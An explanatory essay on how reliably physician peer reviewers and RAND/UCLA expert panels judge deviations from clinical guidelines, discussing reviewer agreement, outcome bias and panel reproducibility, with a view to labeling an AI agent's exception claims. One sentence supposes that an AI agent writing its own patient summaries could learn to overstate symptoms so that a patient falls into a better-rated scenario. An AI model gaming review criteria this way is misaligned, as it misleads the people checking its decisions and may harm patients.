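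Counting adverse events after overrides also misses the harm that can come from obeying an alert. Haloperidol, the drug behind the largest number of interaction alerts in the Boston study, calms severely agitated patients. If a doctor overrides the alert and the patient develops a heart rhythm problem, reviewers can find the injury in the chart. But if a doctor obeys the alert and the untreated patient pulls out a breathing tube, nobody looks for the harm because there was no override to review. To learn whether overriding was better than obeying, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors overrode the alert with similar patients whose doctors obeyed it.

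## Single reviewers judging past care

The pharmacists who reviewed overridden drug alerts agreed closely because they applied existing written criteria. Most deviations don't fit written criteria so neatly, so hospitals usually ask another doctor for an implicit review. Researchers have studied this kind of peer review for decades and found that the verdict depends heavily on which doctor gives it, and often on what happened to the patient afterwards.

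### How a review works

Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, set out a detailed plan for finding out whether English hospitals give emergency patients worse care at weekends. They would pick 4,000 admissions at random from 20 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals. Staff would remove the patients' names and copy only the first seven days of each record, because the researchers were studying care around the time of admission. Eighty experienced doctors would each read 60 records, list any errors, and rate on a five-point scale how close the care came to best practice.

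A second reviewer would independently judge one record in five so that the researchers could measure agreement. After each reviewer had done ten reviews, the researchers would also look for those who found far more or far fewer faults than their colleagues ("hawks" and "doves").

Other projects use the second reviewer to settle the verdict, with a third to arbitrate if the two disagree. Practice varies a lot, according to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a 44-item checklist of what researchers should report when they review records for harm and error. The paper cites a systematic review of studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, a popular method. The tool's designers recommend two independent reviewers and then a confirmatory stage, but only 27% of the studies did this, and 23% did not report their review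 process.

Bion and colleagues did not restrict their sample to patients who died, because choosing cases by outcome would have biased it. Many reviews do start with a patient who came to harm. This makes sense for a hospital looking for mistakes, but the reviewer then knows from the start that something went wrong. A set of exception claims chosen this way would also leave out every unjustified deviation that ended well.

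### How often two reviewers agree

Two reviewers judging the same care usually don't agree very often. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, cite a meta-analysis by Goldman that found an average weighted kappa of 0.31. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. If two reviewers with a kappa of 0.31 each reject 30 of the same 100 exception claims, they have only 15 or 16 rejections in common. A claim rejected by one reviewer would therefore have about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

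Strahl and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Lilford and colleagues, in which kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. Agreement was better when reviewers had explicit criteria. The true figures may be lower, because studies that find poor agreement may be less likely to get published.

Reviews of malpractice claims have produced similar results. Posner and colleagues (1996) had pairs drawn from 30 anaesthesiologists judge the care in 103 claims. The two reviewers agreed on 62% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.37. In an earlier study, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). The paper presented this as a favourable sign for developing shared standards of care, but the p-value doesn't measure how much the reviewers agreed. With so many reviewers and reports, a kappa of 0.3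 could easily produce a p-value that low.

*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) shows most clearly how much individual reviewers differ, because all 30 physicians in the study rated the same 319 cases. Each case described a patient who had a new or worsening problem after leaving hospital. The physicians rated on a six-point scale whether medical care, rather than the patient's disease, had caused the problem. The researchers counted a rating of four or more as an adverse event.

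One physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another found them in 68%. The median kappa between pairs was 0.26, and for at least one pair it was slightly below zero. The 30 physicians unanimously blamed the disease in seven cases and medical care in none. Neither years in practice nor previous experience of peer review explained the differences, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The physicians were judging what caused the harm, not whether a decision was justified, and a sensible treatment can also hurt a patient. Still, the results suggest that a verdict can depend heavily on who reads the record.

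Agreement also depends on the disease. *Profiling quality of care* reports how much of the variation in doctors' ratings came from real differences between patients' records, rather than from differences between reviewers or noise. The share was 0.46 for high blood pressure and diabetes, 0.26 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, and 0.16 for acute conditions. The paper classes high blood pressure and diabetes as having a strong evidence base and the other two as having a weak one. This is a problem for anyone labeling exception claims, because doctors probably have the most room to argue for an exception where the evidence behind the guideline is weak.

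For acute conditions, differences in reviewers' general strictness made up only 20% of the variation. Another 64% was noise, which includes cases where two equally strict reviewers read the same record differently. A statistician could correct for strictness, but removing all of those differences would raise the share due to the patient only from 16% to 20%.

### Hospitals that find fault at different rates

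The US Veterans Health Administration has standard procedures for peer review and trains its reviewers, who assign each case to one of three levels. At level 1, most experienced and competent clinicians would have managed the case similarly. At level 2 they *might* have managed it differently, and at level 3 they *would* have.

*Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022) compared results from 136 of the administration's medical centres. Overall, about 29% of reviews ended at level 2 or 3, but in 2019 the share ranged from 3.5% at one centre to nearly 70% at another. It varied about as widely in 2018.

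If reviewers were picking up bad care, centres that found more fault should have scored worse on other measures of quality. For most measures, there was no correlation. The one exception was that centres that found more fault had better scores for their inpatient care processes, which could easily be a coincidence given how many measures were tested. The strongest correlation was between a centre's peer review findings in 2018 and those in 2019.

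That last result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole range. A centre with few reviews might land at either extreme by luck, but luck would not put the same centres there again a year later. Some centres may send only their most worrying cases to review, and some may have stricter committees. Their care may also differ in ways the quality scores miss, since those scores describe whole hospitals and peer review covers a small selection of cases. The data can't separate these explanations. But a model trained on the pooled verdicts from all 136 centres would partly learn to recognise which hospital a case came from.

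### What the outcome does to the verdict

Reviewers may sometimes agree because they make the same mistake. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether reviewers judge the same care more harshly when the patient's injury is worse. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse.

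They then divided the originals and twins at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

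AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary from a US government agency, describes care with a severe outcome as about 30% more likely to be judged substandard, which is imprecise. If "appropriate" ratings fall from 60% to 29%, for example, the share of other ratings rises from 40% to 71%, an increase of almost four-fifths, and some of those other ratings could have been "impossible to judge". Because every patient in the experiment was injured, the results also don't show how reviewers would rate the same care if the patient had come to no harm, and the gap between those ratings and the ratings for severe outcomes could well be larger.

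One could defend the anaesthesiologists on the grounds that a permanent injury may be a clue that the doctor reacted slowly, even if the summary doesn't mention it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) accept that an outcome can reasonably affect a verdict when the decision maker may have known something the judge does not. An outcome can also teach people about the odds in similar future cases. But it should not affect the verdict when the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, so Baron and Hershey gave their subjects all of that information, including the probabilities.

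In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the man dies. Twenty undergraduates rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

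The students saw both versions at different points in a questionnaire, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may understate the effect. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given higher ratings on average to decisions that turned out well. Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told subjects that the physician knew no more than they did and would not perform the operation himself. They also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. They still found a bias, though a smaller one.

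Study participants who judged choices between simple gambles thought less of a choice if they learned that the rejected option would have paid more. Reviewers of medical care may react the same way if shown a statistical estimate of how the other treatment would have worked.

Outcome bias is different from *hindsight bias*, in which people who know what happened think it was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it themselves, and it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist could excusably have missed it. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their stories to keep hindsight bias out. In a real case, a reviewer may overestimate how predictable a stroke was and also blame the doctor just because it happened.

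Outcomes mattered less in another experiment. Researchers in Iowa sent randomly chosen doctors short descriptions of malpractice cases, with key quotes from the expert witnesses on both sides, and asked whether the doctor in each case should have referred the patient to a specialist. The researchers had altered the facts in some of the descriptions. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected the answers, but changing the symptoms the patient came in with affected them substantially.

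The difference has several possible explanations. The Iowa doctors had to say what should have been done for the patient, which may have directed their attention to the symptoms, whereas Caplan's reviewers had to grade a colleague. The Iowa doctors had also read the best arguments from both sides, and Baron and Hershey found some evidence that outcomes affect judgments partly by drawing attention to the arguments on one side. Finally, the Iowa doctors knew that each case had led to a lawsuit, so they may have assumed that it ended badly whatever the description said.

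The Iowa surveys may also have been too small to detect the effect. About 220 primary care doctors replied across seven versions of the survey, or about 31 per version if they were evenly spread. A comparison between two versions would then have a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points. A shift as large as Caplan's would probably have shown up, but one half that size could easily have been missed. It would be worth finding out whether the wording of the question explains the difference, because the wording is easy to change. For example, a reviewer could answer "What would you have done for this patient?" before answering "Was this doctor justified?"

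### What more reviewers can and can't fix

If one reviewer is unreliable, the obvious solution is to ask several and average their ratings. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how much this helps. Think of each rating as the sum of something that all reviewers respond to in the record and an error that is peculiar to one reviewer. If the common part makes up a share *r* of the variation in single ratings, errors make up the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* independent reviewers leaves the common part alone and divides the variation due to error by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

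*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which is the same as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kappa is not identical to *r*, but it is close enough for a rough calculation. With Goldman's 0.31, five reviewers together reach a reliability of 1.55 / 2.24, or about 0.69, and nine reach about 0.80. The table also applies the formula to the figures from *Profiling quality of care*.

| Type of case | One reviewer | Five | Nine | Reviewers needed for 0.80 |
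|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, diabetes | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Goldman's average | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 9 |
| COPD | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 12 |
| Acute conditions | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 21 |

Hardly anyone will pay 21 doctors to read one record, but Forster and colleagues suggest that fewer can be enough for a yes-or-no question. They used a statistical model to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. The average reviewer recognised an estimated 64% of true adverse events and correctly cleared 83% of the other cases. When one such reviewer reports an adverse event, there is about a 77% chance that it is real. To be at least 95% sure, a researcher would need three out of three reviewers to say yes, or three out of four.

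Both calculations assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Outcome bias violates this assumption, because reviewers who know that the patient died are likely to err in the same direction. The Spearman–Brown formula treats this shared error as agreement, and averaging the reviewers' judgments doesn't remove it. A panel's reliability measures how well it would agree with another panel of the same kind, whether or not their judgments are correct.

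A majority vote can even make the problem worse. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would approve a decision if the patient's injury were temporary, and 29% if it were permanent, the shift Caplan and colleagues found. With a single reviewer, the severity of the injury changes the chance of approval by 31 percentage points. With nine independent reviewers, the chance of majority approval is 73% for the temporary injury and 9% for the permanent one. Voting removes much of the randomness from the verdict, but it widens the gap caused by the outcome to 64 points.

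The model used by Forster and colleagues can't detect this kind of error either, because it has no independent source of truth and treats whatever the reviewers tend to agree on as correct. It also gives a 2% chance that there was an adverse event if 10 of the 30 physicians report one, but a chance of over 99% if 14 do, which is still a minority. Four more opinions from people who trained in the same profession and read the same summary don't justify that much certainty.

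### Attempts to make reviews better

The most direct remedy for outcome bias is to hide the outcome. If Caplan's reviewers had not been told how the cases ended, the two cases in each pair would have been identical and the effect could not have arisen. The seven-day cut-off in the protocol of Bion and colleagues partly hides the outcome, because reviewers can't see what happened later, although the researchers chose it for a different reason. Someone who collects exception claims could go further and cut the record at the moment of the decision.

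Hiding the outcome from reviewers only works if the choice of cases doesn't reveal it. If a hospital reviews only deaths, reviewers know the outcome even when it is removed from the record. Hiding the outcome also removes some legitimate clues to what the doctor could have known. And it may make reviewers appear less reliable. If they all react to outcomes in the same way, that reaction raises their agreement, so kappa may fall when the outcome is hidden, even though the verdicts have become fairer. A developer who chose a review method only for its high kappa could therefore reject this remedy.

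Outcome and hindsight bias may matter most when a doctor withheld a treatment. Griffey and colleagues note that some researchers exclude such omissions from their studies, partly because they think these biases affect judgments of omissions especially strongly. Many exception claims are about omissions, including the one for the 82-year-old woman who did not get an anticoagulant.

Structured forms and training are more popular, and the evidence for them is mixed. Strahl and colleagues tested both on German doctors' reports about whether people were fit to work. They wrote a manual with 22 detailed questions and one overall question about whether the report's reasoning was coherent. For the detailed questions, the manual defined mild, clear and serious deficiencies. Nineteen doctors took a two-day course and then rated the same 20 reports over several months.

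On the overall question, their agreement was 0.39 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. With 19 reviewers, that means a correlation of about 0.36 between any two of them, not much better than Goldman's average despite the manual and the course. The doctors agreed most (0.89) on whether the report used the standard cover and back page, and least (0.09) on how well it assessed the person's limitations at work, which was the purpose of the report. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But a form can't do much to improve agreement on a question that calls for judgement unless it replaces that question with one reviewers can answer by looking.

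*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes a review that combined nearly all the usual precautions. Its 67 experienced doctors had a day of training, written guidance and a structured form, and they worked only at hospitals where they had no previous connection. To reduce false alarms, they discussed with an expert reviewer every death that seemed at all avoidable. Bion and colleagues report that the doctors classed 3.6% of 3,400 deaths as avoidable, and that the figure fell below 1% after adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers.

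Such a large correction is possible because avoidable deaths are rare. If 10 of 1,000 deaths were avoidable, a reviewer who catches 64% of avoidable deaths would find about 6. If the same reviewer wrongly flags only 3% of the other 990, that adds about 30. The reviewer would then report about 36 avoidable deaths, or 3.6%, and five in six of them would be mistakes.

The same thing could happen with exception claims. The panel in Persell's study rejected 3.1% of the claims it reviewed. If its members wrongly rejected even two in every hundred good claims, most of the rejected claims were justified. Someone who wants to penalise bad exceptions should therefore get extra reviews of the claims that the first reviewer rejects. Some approved claims also need rechecking, or the bad ones among them will go undetected.

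Some projects test reviewers before letting them start. Griffey and colleagues describe a study of children's care in which each reviewer had to reach a kappa of 0.8 with one of the researchers. The organisers tested the reviewers again two weeks into data collection, retrained those who fell short, and moved anyone who still couldn't reach the target to other work. This should certainly raise agreement, but it does so by selecting people who judge cases as the researcher does and so share the researcher's mistakes.

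Discussion between reviewers has a similar weakness. Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of physicians rate hospital records separately, discuss their differences and rate the records again. Members of the same pair agreed much more after talking, but their new ratings hardly agreed any better with those of other pairs. If the discussions had mostly corrected mistakes, such as one reviewer missing a laboratory result that the other noticed, the pairs should have moved closer to one another as well.

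*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites the same pattern in the review of scientific papers, where separate groups often agree less with each other after their members have talked. One person may persuade the others by being confident or senior, and Griffey and colleagues warn of dominance and groupthink in group reviews. Bion and colleagues planned to ask their reviewers not to discuss records, reasoning that discussion does not improve reliability.

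A less drastic option is to have reviewers write down their verdicts before they talk. In one project that Griffey and colleagues quote, two physicians rated each record independently, then met to check that they had read it correctly. They had to mark any rating they changed on the form. Anyone who later uses the label can then see whether the physicians agreed initially or only after one of them changed a rating.

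## Expert panels rating heart and artery procedures

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for measuring how often patients had procedures they didn't need or missed ones they did. Trials rarely covered the exact mix of symptoms, test results and medical history that a doctor faced, so the researchers asked panels of experts to judge what the trials hadn't covered. Panelists write down their ratings before discussing them, as some case reviewers do, but they rate types of patient rather than individual records.

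Much of the research on how well this works concerns two procedures on arteries. *Coronary revascularisation* restores blood flow to the heart. A surgeon can route blood around a narrowed artery (bypass surgery), or a cardiologist can widen the artery from inside with a balloon (angioplasty). *Carotid endarterectomy* clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

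*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. The organisers first review the research, including weaker studies where there are no good trials, and write a list of patient scenarios. One revascularisation scenario describes a patient with severe angina (chest pain from the heart) despite the best drug treatment, two narrowed arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

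The panel usually has about nine members, often nominated by specialist societies. Each member privately rates every scenario from 1 (the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Panellists must ignore cost and imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital. They then meet for a day or two, and each sees the spread of everyone's ratings next to their own. A moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios on which they differed, but doesn't push them to agree, because the aim is to find out whether they do. Sometimes they find that they had pictured different patients, so they rewrite a definition or split a scenario in two. Finally, they rate every scenario again individually.

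A procedure is judged appropriate if the median of the second ratings is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panellists disagree too much, the verdict is uncertain whatever the median. With nine panellists, disagreement usually means that at least three rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. A procedure is therefore appropriate if five or more panellists rate it 7 or higher and no more than two rate it 3 or lower.

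Suppose a panel rates bypass surgery for the patient with severe angina. The first row of the table shows nine invented ratings, and the other rows change one or two of them.

| Ratings | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | Appropriate |
| 2, 3, 5, **6**, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Appropriate |
| 2, 3, 5, **6**, **6**, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Uncertain |
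| 2, 3, **3**, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Uncertain |

If one panellist lowers a 7 to a 6, the verdict stays the same, but if two do, it changes to uncertain. In the last row, one panellist who was already lukewarm about surgery lowers a 5 to a 3. This also changes the verdict to uncertain, although six of the nine panellists still favour surgery and the median is unchanged.

Researchers in Madrid developed another definition of disagreement, which works for panels of any size. A panel disagrees if the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its ratings is larger than 2.35 + 1.5*d*, where *d* is the distance between the middle of that range and 5. In the last row of the table, the percentiles are 4.6 and 7.6, so the range is 3.0 and its middle is 6.1. The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.1 = 4.0, so by this definition there is no disagreement and surgery is appropriate. In the first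 tests, the two definitions gave different answers for only 96 of 5,566 scenarios.

A panel's verdict can depend on one or two votes. After a Spanish panel rated about 2,000 revascularisation scenarios in 1996, the organisers looked for apparent contradictions, such as a procedure rated appropriate for a patient on poor drug treatment but not for the same patient on the best drugs. They found 90, and most would have had a different verdict if one or two panellists had shifted their ratings slightly. The panel met again and changed some verdicts, almost always in favour of the procedure.

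### What "uncertain" can mean

A rating of 5 can mean that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist can't tell. A panel can also rate a procedure "uncertain" because some members are convinced it helps and others that it harms.

The reason for an uncertain verdict matters to a doctor who has to defend an exception. If the benefits and harms are equal, either choice is reasonable and the patient's wishes can settle it. If nobody knows how they compare, more research would help, and Fitch and colleagues suggest using uncertain verdicts to decide where trials are most needed. If the panellists disagree, a doctor's chance of approval from a single reviewer depends on which panellist does the review. Anyone who collects labels should therefore keep all nine ratings as well as the verdict.

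The "uncertain" rating is also too common to discard. Cardiovascular Business cites a 2011 American study of patients who had angioplasty or a similar procedure for a non-acute condition. In that study, 50% were classed as appropriate candidates, 38% as uncertain and 12% as inappropriate. If a developer needs a yes-or-no label, the share of bad decisions is 12% if uncertain cases count as acceptable and 50% if they count as bad.

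In 2013 the American criteria replaced "uncertain" with "may be appropriate" and "inappropriate" with "rarely appropriate", according to *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States*. The new wording is more accurate, but it makes the rating less useful for judging a claim that a patient was an exception, because a doctor can always reply that the patient was one of the rare appropriate cases.

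### Rating a scenario instead of a finished case

A panellist who rates a scenario can't show outcome bias, as a peer reviewer can, because there is no outcome yet. Doctors can also look up the rating before they decide, so they know the standard they will have to meet. Once the ratings exist, a developer could use them to label thousands of an AI agent's decisions on the day the agent makes them.

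However, a claim that a patient is an exception usually depends on something the scenario leaves out. Suppose a surgeon refuses to operate on a patient with advanced dementia. If the scenario doesn't mention dementia, an "appropriate" rating for surgery doesn't show that the surgeon was wrong, because the panellists were picturing an average patient. The organisers could add dementia to the scenarios, but each new yes-or-no fact doubles their number. Fitch and colleagues put the practical limit at about 2,000 scenarios, and eleven such facts produce 2,048.

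The rating is also only as reliable as the facts used to look it up, which the doctor usually supplies. *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Patients With Stable Coronary Artery Disease*, which examined American veterans' hospitals, cites a 2019 report that doctors may "game" these criteria by recording worse symptoms than the patient has. An AI agent that writes its own patient summaries could learn to do the same, because a small change in the description can move a patient into a scenario with a better rating.

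A rating of "appropriate" means that a procedure is worth doing, but withholding it isn't necessarily wrong. Panels can rate necessity separately in a third round. They call a procedure *necessary* only if it is appropriate, it would be improper not to offer it, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the expected benefit isn't small. Someone labeling withheld treatments should use the necessity ratings, or they will penalize doctors for leaving out procedures that the panel considered optional.

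### Whether another panel would agree

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues tested how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel. They randomly drew three parallel panels for coronary revascularisation and three for hysterectomy (removal of the womb) from experts nominated by specialist societies. Each panel had nine members from several specialties, and all three panels for a procedure rated the same scenarios.

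| Question | Agreement between two panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularisation inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularisation necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

These kappas are well above the average of 0.31 for single reviewers, as expected when several people's ratings are combined. But the 95% agreement in the first row is less reassuring than it sounds. With a kappa of only 0.52, the panels must have called revascularisation inappropriate in just 5% or 6% of scenarios. When one panel did so, another would have agreed only a little more than half the time. The same calculation for "necessary" gives about nine times in ten. Panels are therefore much better at identifying patients who should be offered revascularisation than patients who shouldn't have it. This favours using panels to judge exception claims about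 withheld procedures.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning that it was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the method may be useful for comparing populations but should not be used alone to direct the care of individual patients. A developer who uses panel ratings to label single exception claims comes close to the use they advised against.

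Fitch and colleagues suspect that panels are more reliable when they have strong research to work from, as they did for revascularisation. The raw agreement fits this idea, but the kappas for inappropriate use don't, because they are almost identical for the two procedures.

Practising doctors can differ from a panel much more than panels differ from each other. In *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, a group of physicians rated 68 scenarios that an American panel had already rated. The group's verdict matched the panel's on 84% of them, but individual physicians' agreement with the panel ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.76 down to 0.05, which is hardly better than chance. A doctor near the bottom of that range would often need to file exception claims to practise as he thinks best.

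*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* reports that agreement rises between the first and second ratings, and that many ratings move from equivocal to definite. The meeting may clear up misunderstandings, or persuasive members may win over the others. Ratings from one panel aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Hofer's results from pairs of physicians are a reason to interpret the rise cautiously.

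The mix of specialties on a panel also affects its ratings. Doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties, with primary care doctors lowest. One American revascularisation panel had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform procedures such as angioplasty, one cardiologist who doesn't, and two internists. Six of the nine performed some form of revascularisation, one more than the five votes needed for a rating of "appropriate". These specialists don't always vote together, because surgeons and cardiologists may each prefer their own procedure, but a panel with more internists would probably have rated revascularisation appropriate less often.

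Fitch and colleagues also advise organisers to avoid people with rigid views on the subject. This should improve the discussion, but it also makes disagreement less likely, so some procedures may get a definite verdict only because the organisers didn't invite their strongest critics. Comparing Shekelle's three panels can't reveal this problem, because the researchers chose all the members from the same list and gave each panel a similar mix.

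### Patients who didn't get the recommended surgery

Even if every panel agreed, patients might do no better when doctors followed the panels' advice. Harry Hemingway and colleagues (2001) tested this on 2,552 patients with coronary artery disease in Britain. According to *Coronary Revascularization Procedures Underused in the UK*, a news report on the study, a nine-member panel rated bypass surgery and angioplasty on the 9-point scale. The researchers then compared patients who had these procedures with those who received only drugs.

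Bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 patients by the panel's criteria, but 26% of them (about 350) got only drugs. Those patients died or had heart attacks at about four times the rate of the patients who had surgery (hazard ratio 4.08, 95% confidence interval 2.82 to 5.93), and their odds of having angina were about three times as high. Outcomes also tracked the appropriateness ratings across the whole scale (p = 0.002).

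This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the panel was right and the doctors who withheld surgery were wrong. Those doctors had met the patients, and may have withheld surgery from some because they had failing lungs or advanced cancer. Such patients often die early whatever treatment they get, so confounding by indication could again make justified exceptions look like mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much frailty could explain. Suppose that half of very frail patients die or have a heart attack during the study, compared with 5% of everyone else, and that surgery makes no difference to either group. If 2% of the surgical patients are very frail, then 41% of the drug-treated patients would have to be very frail for their rate to be four times that of the surgical patients. It's hard to believe that doctors sorted patients so thoroughly. But if 15% of the drug-treated patients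 were very frail, frailty alone would double their rate, and surgery would only have to halve the risk to account for the rest. So surgery probably helped many of these patients, but by much less than a factor of four.

The trend across the ratings doesn't rule out confounding either. Doctors may treat quite healthy patients with drugs when the case for surgery is weak, but withhold surgery only from extremely ill patients when the case is very strong. The drug-treated patients would then fare worse as the rating rose, even if surgery did nothing. An earlier American study, which Fitch and colleagues cite, adjusted for differences between patients and still found lower mortality among those who got a revascularisation that a panel had rated necessary. But researchers can adjust only for what is in their data, which often doesn't include a doctor's impression that a patient won't survive an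 operation.

Modest (2001) objected to the criteria themselves in *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, a letter replying to Hemingway. He argued that recommendations for surgery rested largely on data from the 1970s and early 1980s, before doctors had aggressive drug treatments for angina and cholesterol. If so, a panel that relied on those data could have overrated surgery for patients taking modern drugs.

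A trial can separate the effect of a procedure from the doctor's reasons for choosing it. *Optimal medical therapy with or without PCI for stable coronary disease* (2007) reports the COURAGE trial, which randomly assigned patients to drugs alone or drugs plus PCI (angioplasty and stents). Death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 20.0% of the PCI group and 19.5% of the drugs-only group (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.27).

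Researchers later used the 2012 American criteria to sort the COURAGE patients. They could match 1,987 of the 2,287 to a scenario, and PCI was appropriate for 1,334 of these. PCI made no significant difference to deaths or heart attacks in any category. Among the "appropriate" patients, those who had PCI had somewhat less angina a month later, averaging 80 points on a 100-point scale where higher scores mean less frequent angina, compared with 75 for those on drugs alone. They were also less likely to need another procedure.

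These results don't contradict the rating, since panels count relief of pain as a benefit. But a doctor who withheld PCI from one of these patients denied the patient a modest improvement in symptoms, and there is no good evidence that he put the patient's life at risk. COURAGE doesn't affect Hemingway's main result, which concerned bypass surgery, a treatment the trial didn't test. The trial also isn't a fully independent check on the 2012 criteria, because its results came out five years earlier and the panel could have read them.

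### Experts who contradicted their own ratings

Panellists are supposed to rate a procedure by weighing its benefits against its harms. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, tested whether they do. Eight physicians who had rated carotid endarterectomy for RAND and UCLA were asked about 45 of the scenarios. For each one, they estimated the probability of important outcomes, such as a stroke within a year, with and without surgery. McClellan and Brook used these estimates to calculate how appropriate surgery was and compared the results with the physicians' original ratings.

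If the ratings reflected expected benefit, the two rankings should have been similar. The correlation between them was significantly positive for only two of the eight physicians, and it ranged from −0.38 to 0.45. With 45 scenarios, a correlation of −0.38 is also unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one expert tended to rate surgery higher in scenarios where his own estimates implied it would help less.

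Part of the explanation was that the experts expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without surgery. Suppose an expert estimates a very sick patient's risk of stroke at 30% without surgery and 29% with it, and a healthier patient's at 10% and 5%. By these estimates, surgery helps the healthier patient five times as much. But the sick patient seems to need help more, and an overall rating may reflect that need. The rest of the explanation was that clinical details, such as a patient's symptoms, affected the overall ratings much more consistently than they affected the estimates.

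This weakens the case for treating consensus as a stand-in for benefit. If nine experts all rate surgery highly for the sickest patients, another panel may well do the same, but agreement within or between panels doesn't show that these patients gain the most from surgery.

The estimates could be at fault instead, though. Benefit is the difference between two probabilities, and people can easily get a small difference wrong even if each probability is roughly right. If each estimate is typically off by three percentage points, and the errors are independent, the difference will typically be off by about four, nearly as much as the healthier patient's whole benefit. McClellan and Brook found that the experts' relative estimates for common scenarios matched observed stroke rates very well, but experts can know which patients have more strokes without knowing how many strokes surgery prevents.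 McClellan and Brook suggested giving panels specific outcome data to anchor their judgments.

Later trials gave more support to the overall ratings. When the first endarterectomy panel met in 1984, its members had only one randomised trial to draw on, and six more appeared over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, these trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the endarterectomies performed, so most operations were still supported only by the panel's opinion. Even so, a panel can evidently reach sound verdicts that its members' probability estimates don't support.

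### Panels and guidelines that share a view

A panel used to judge deviations from a guideline may repeat the guideline's own mistakes. Specialist societies often write the guidelines, and they also nominate panellists. Fitch and colleagues recommend involving the societies partly because the societies are then more likely to support the results. The panellists have also read much the same research as the people who wrote the guideline. If that research is out of date, as Modest argued it was for bypass surgery, a doctor who deviates because he has noticed the problem will probably be wrong both by the guideline's standard and in the panel's judgment.

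Panel members have strong reasons to side with the guideline, so their agreement with it adds little evidence against a claim that a patient was a justified exception. Their disagreement with it about a certain kind of patient is more informative.

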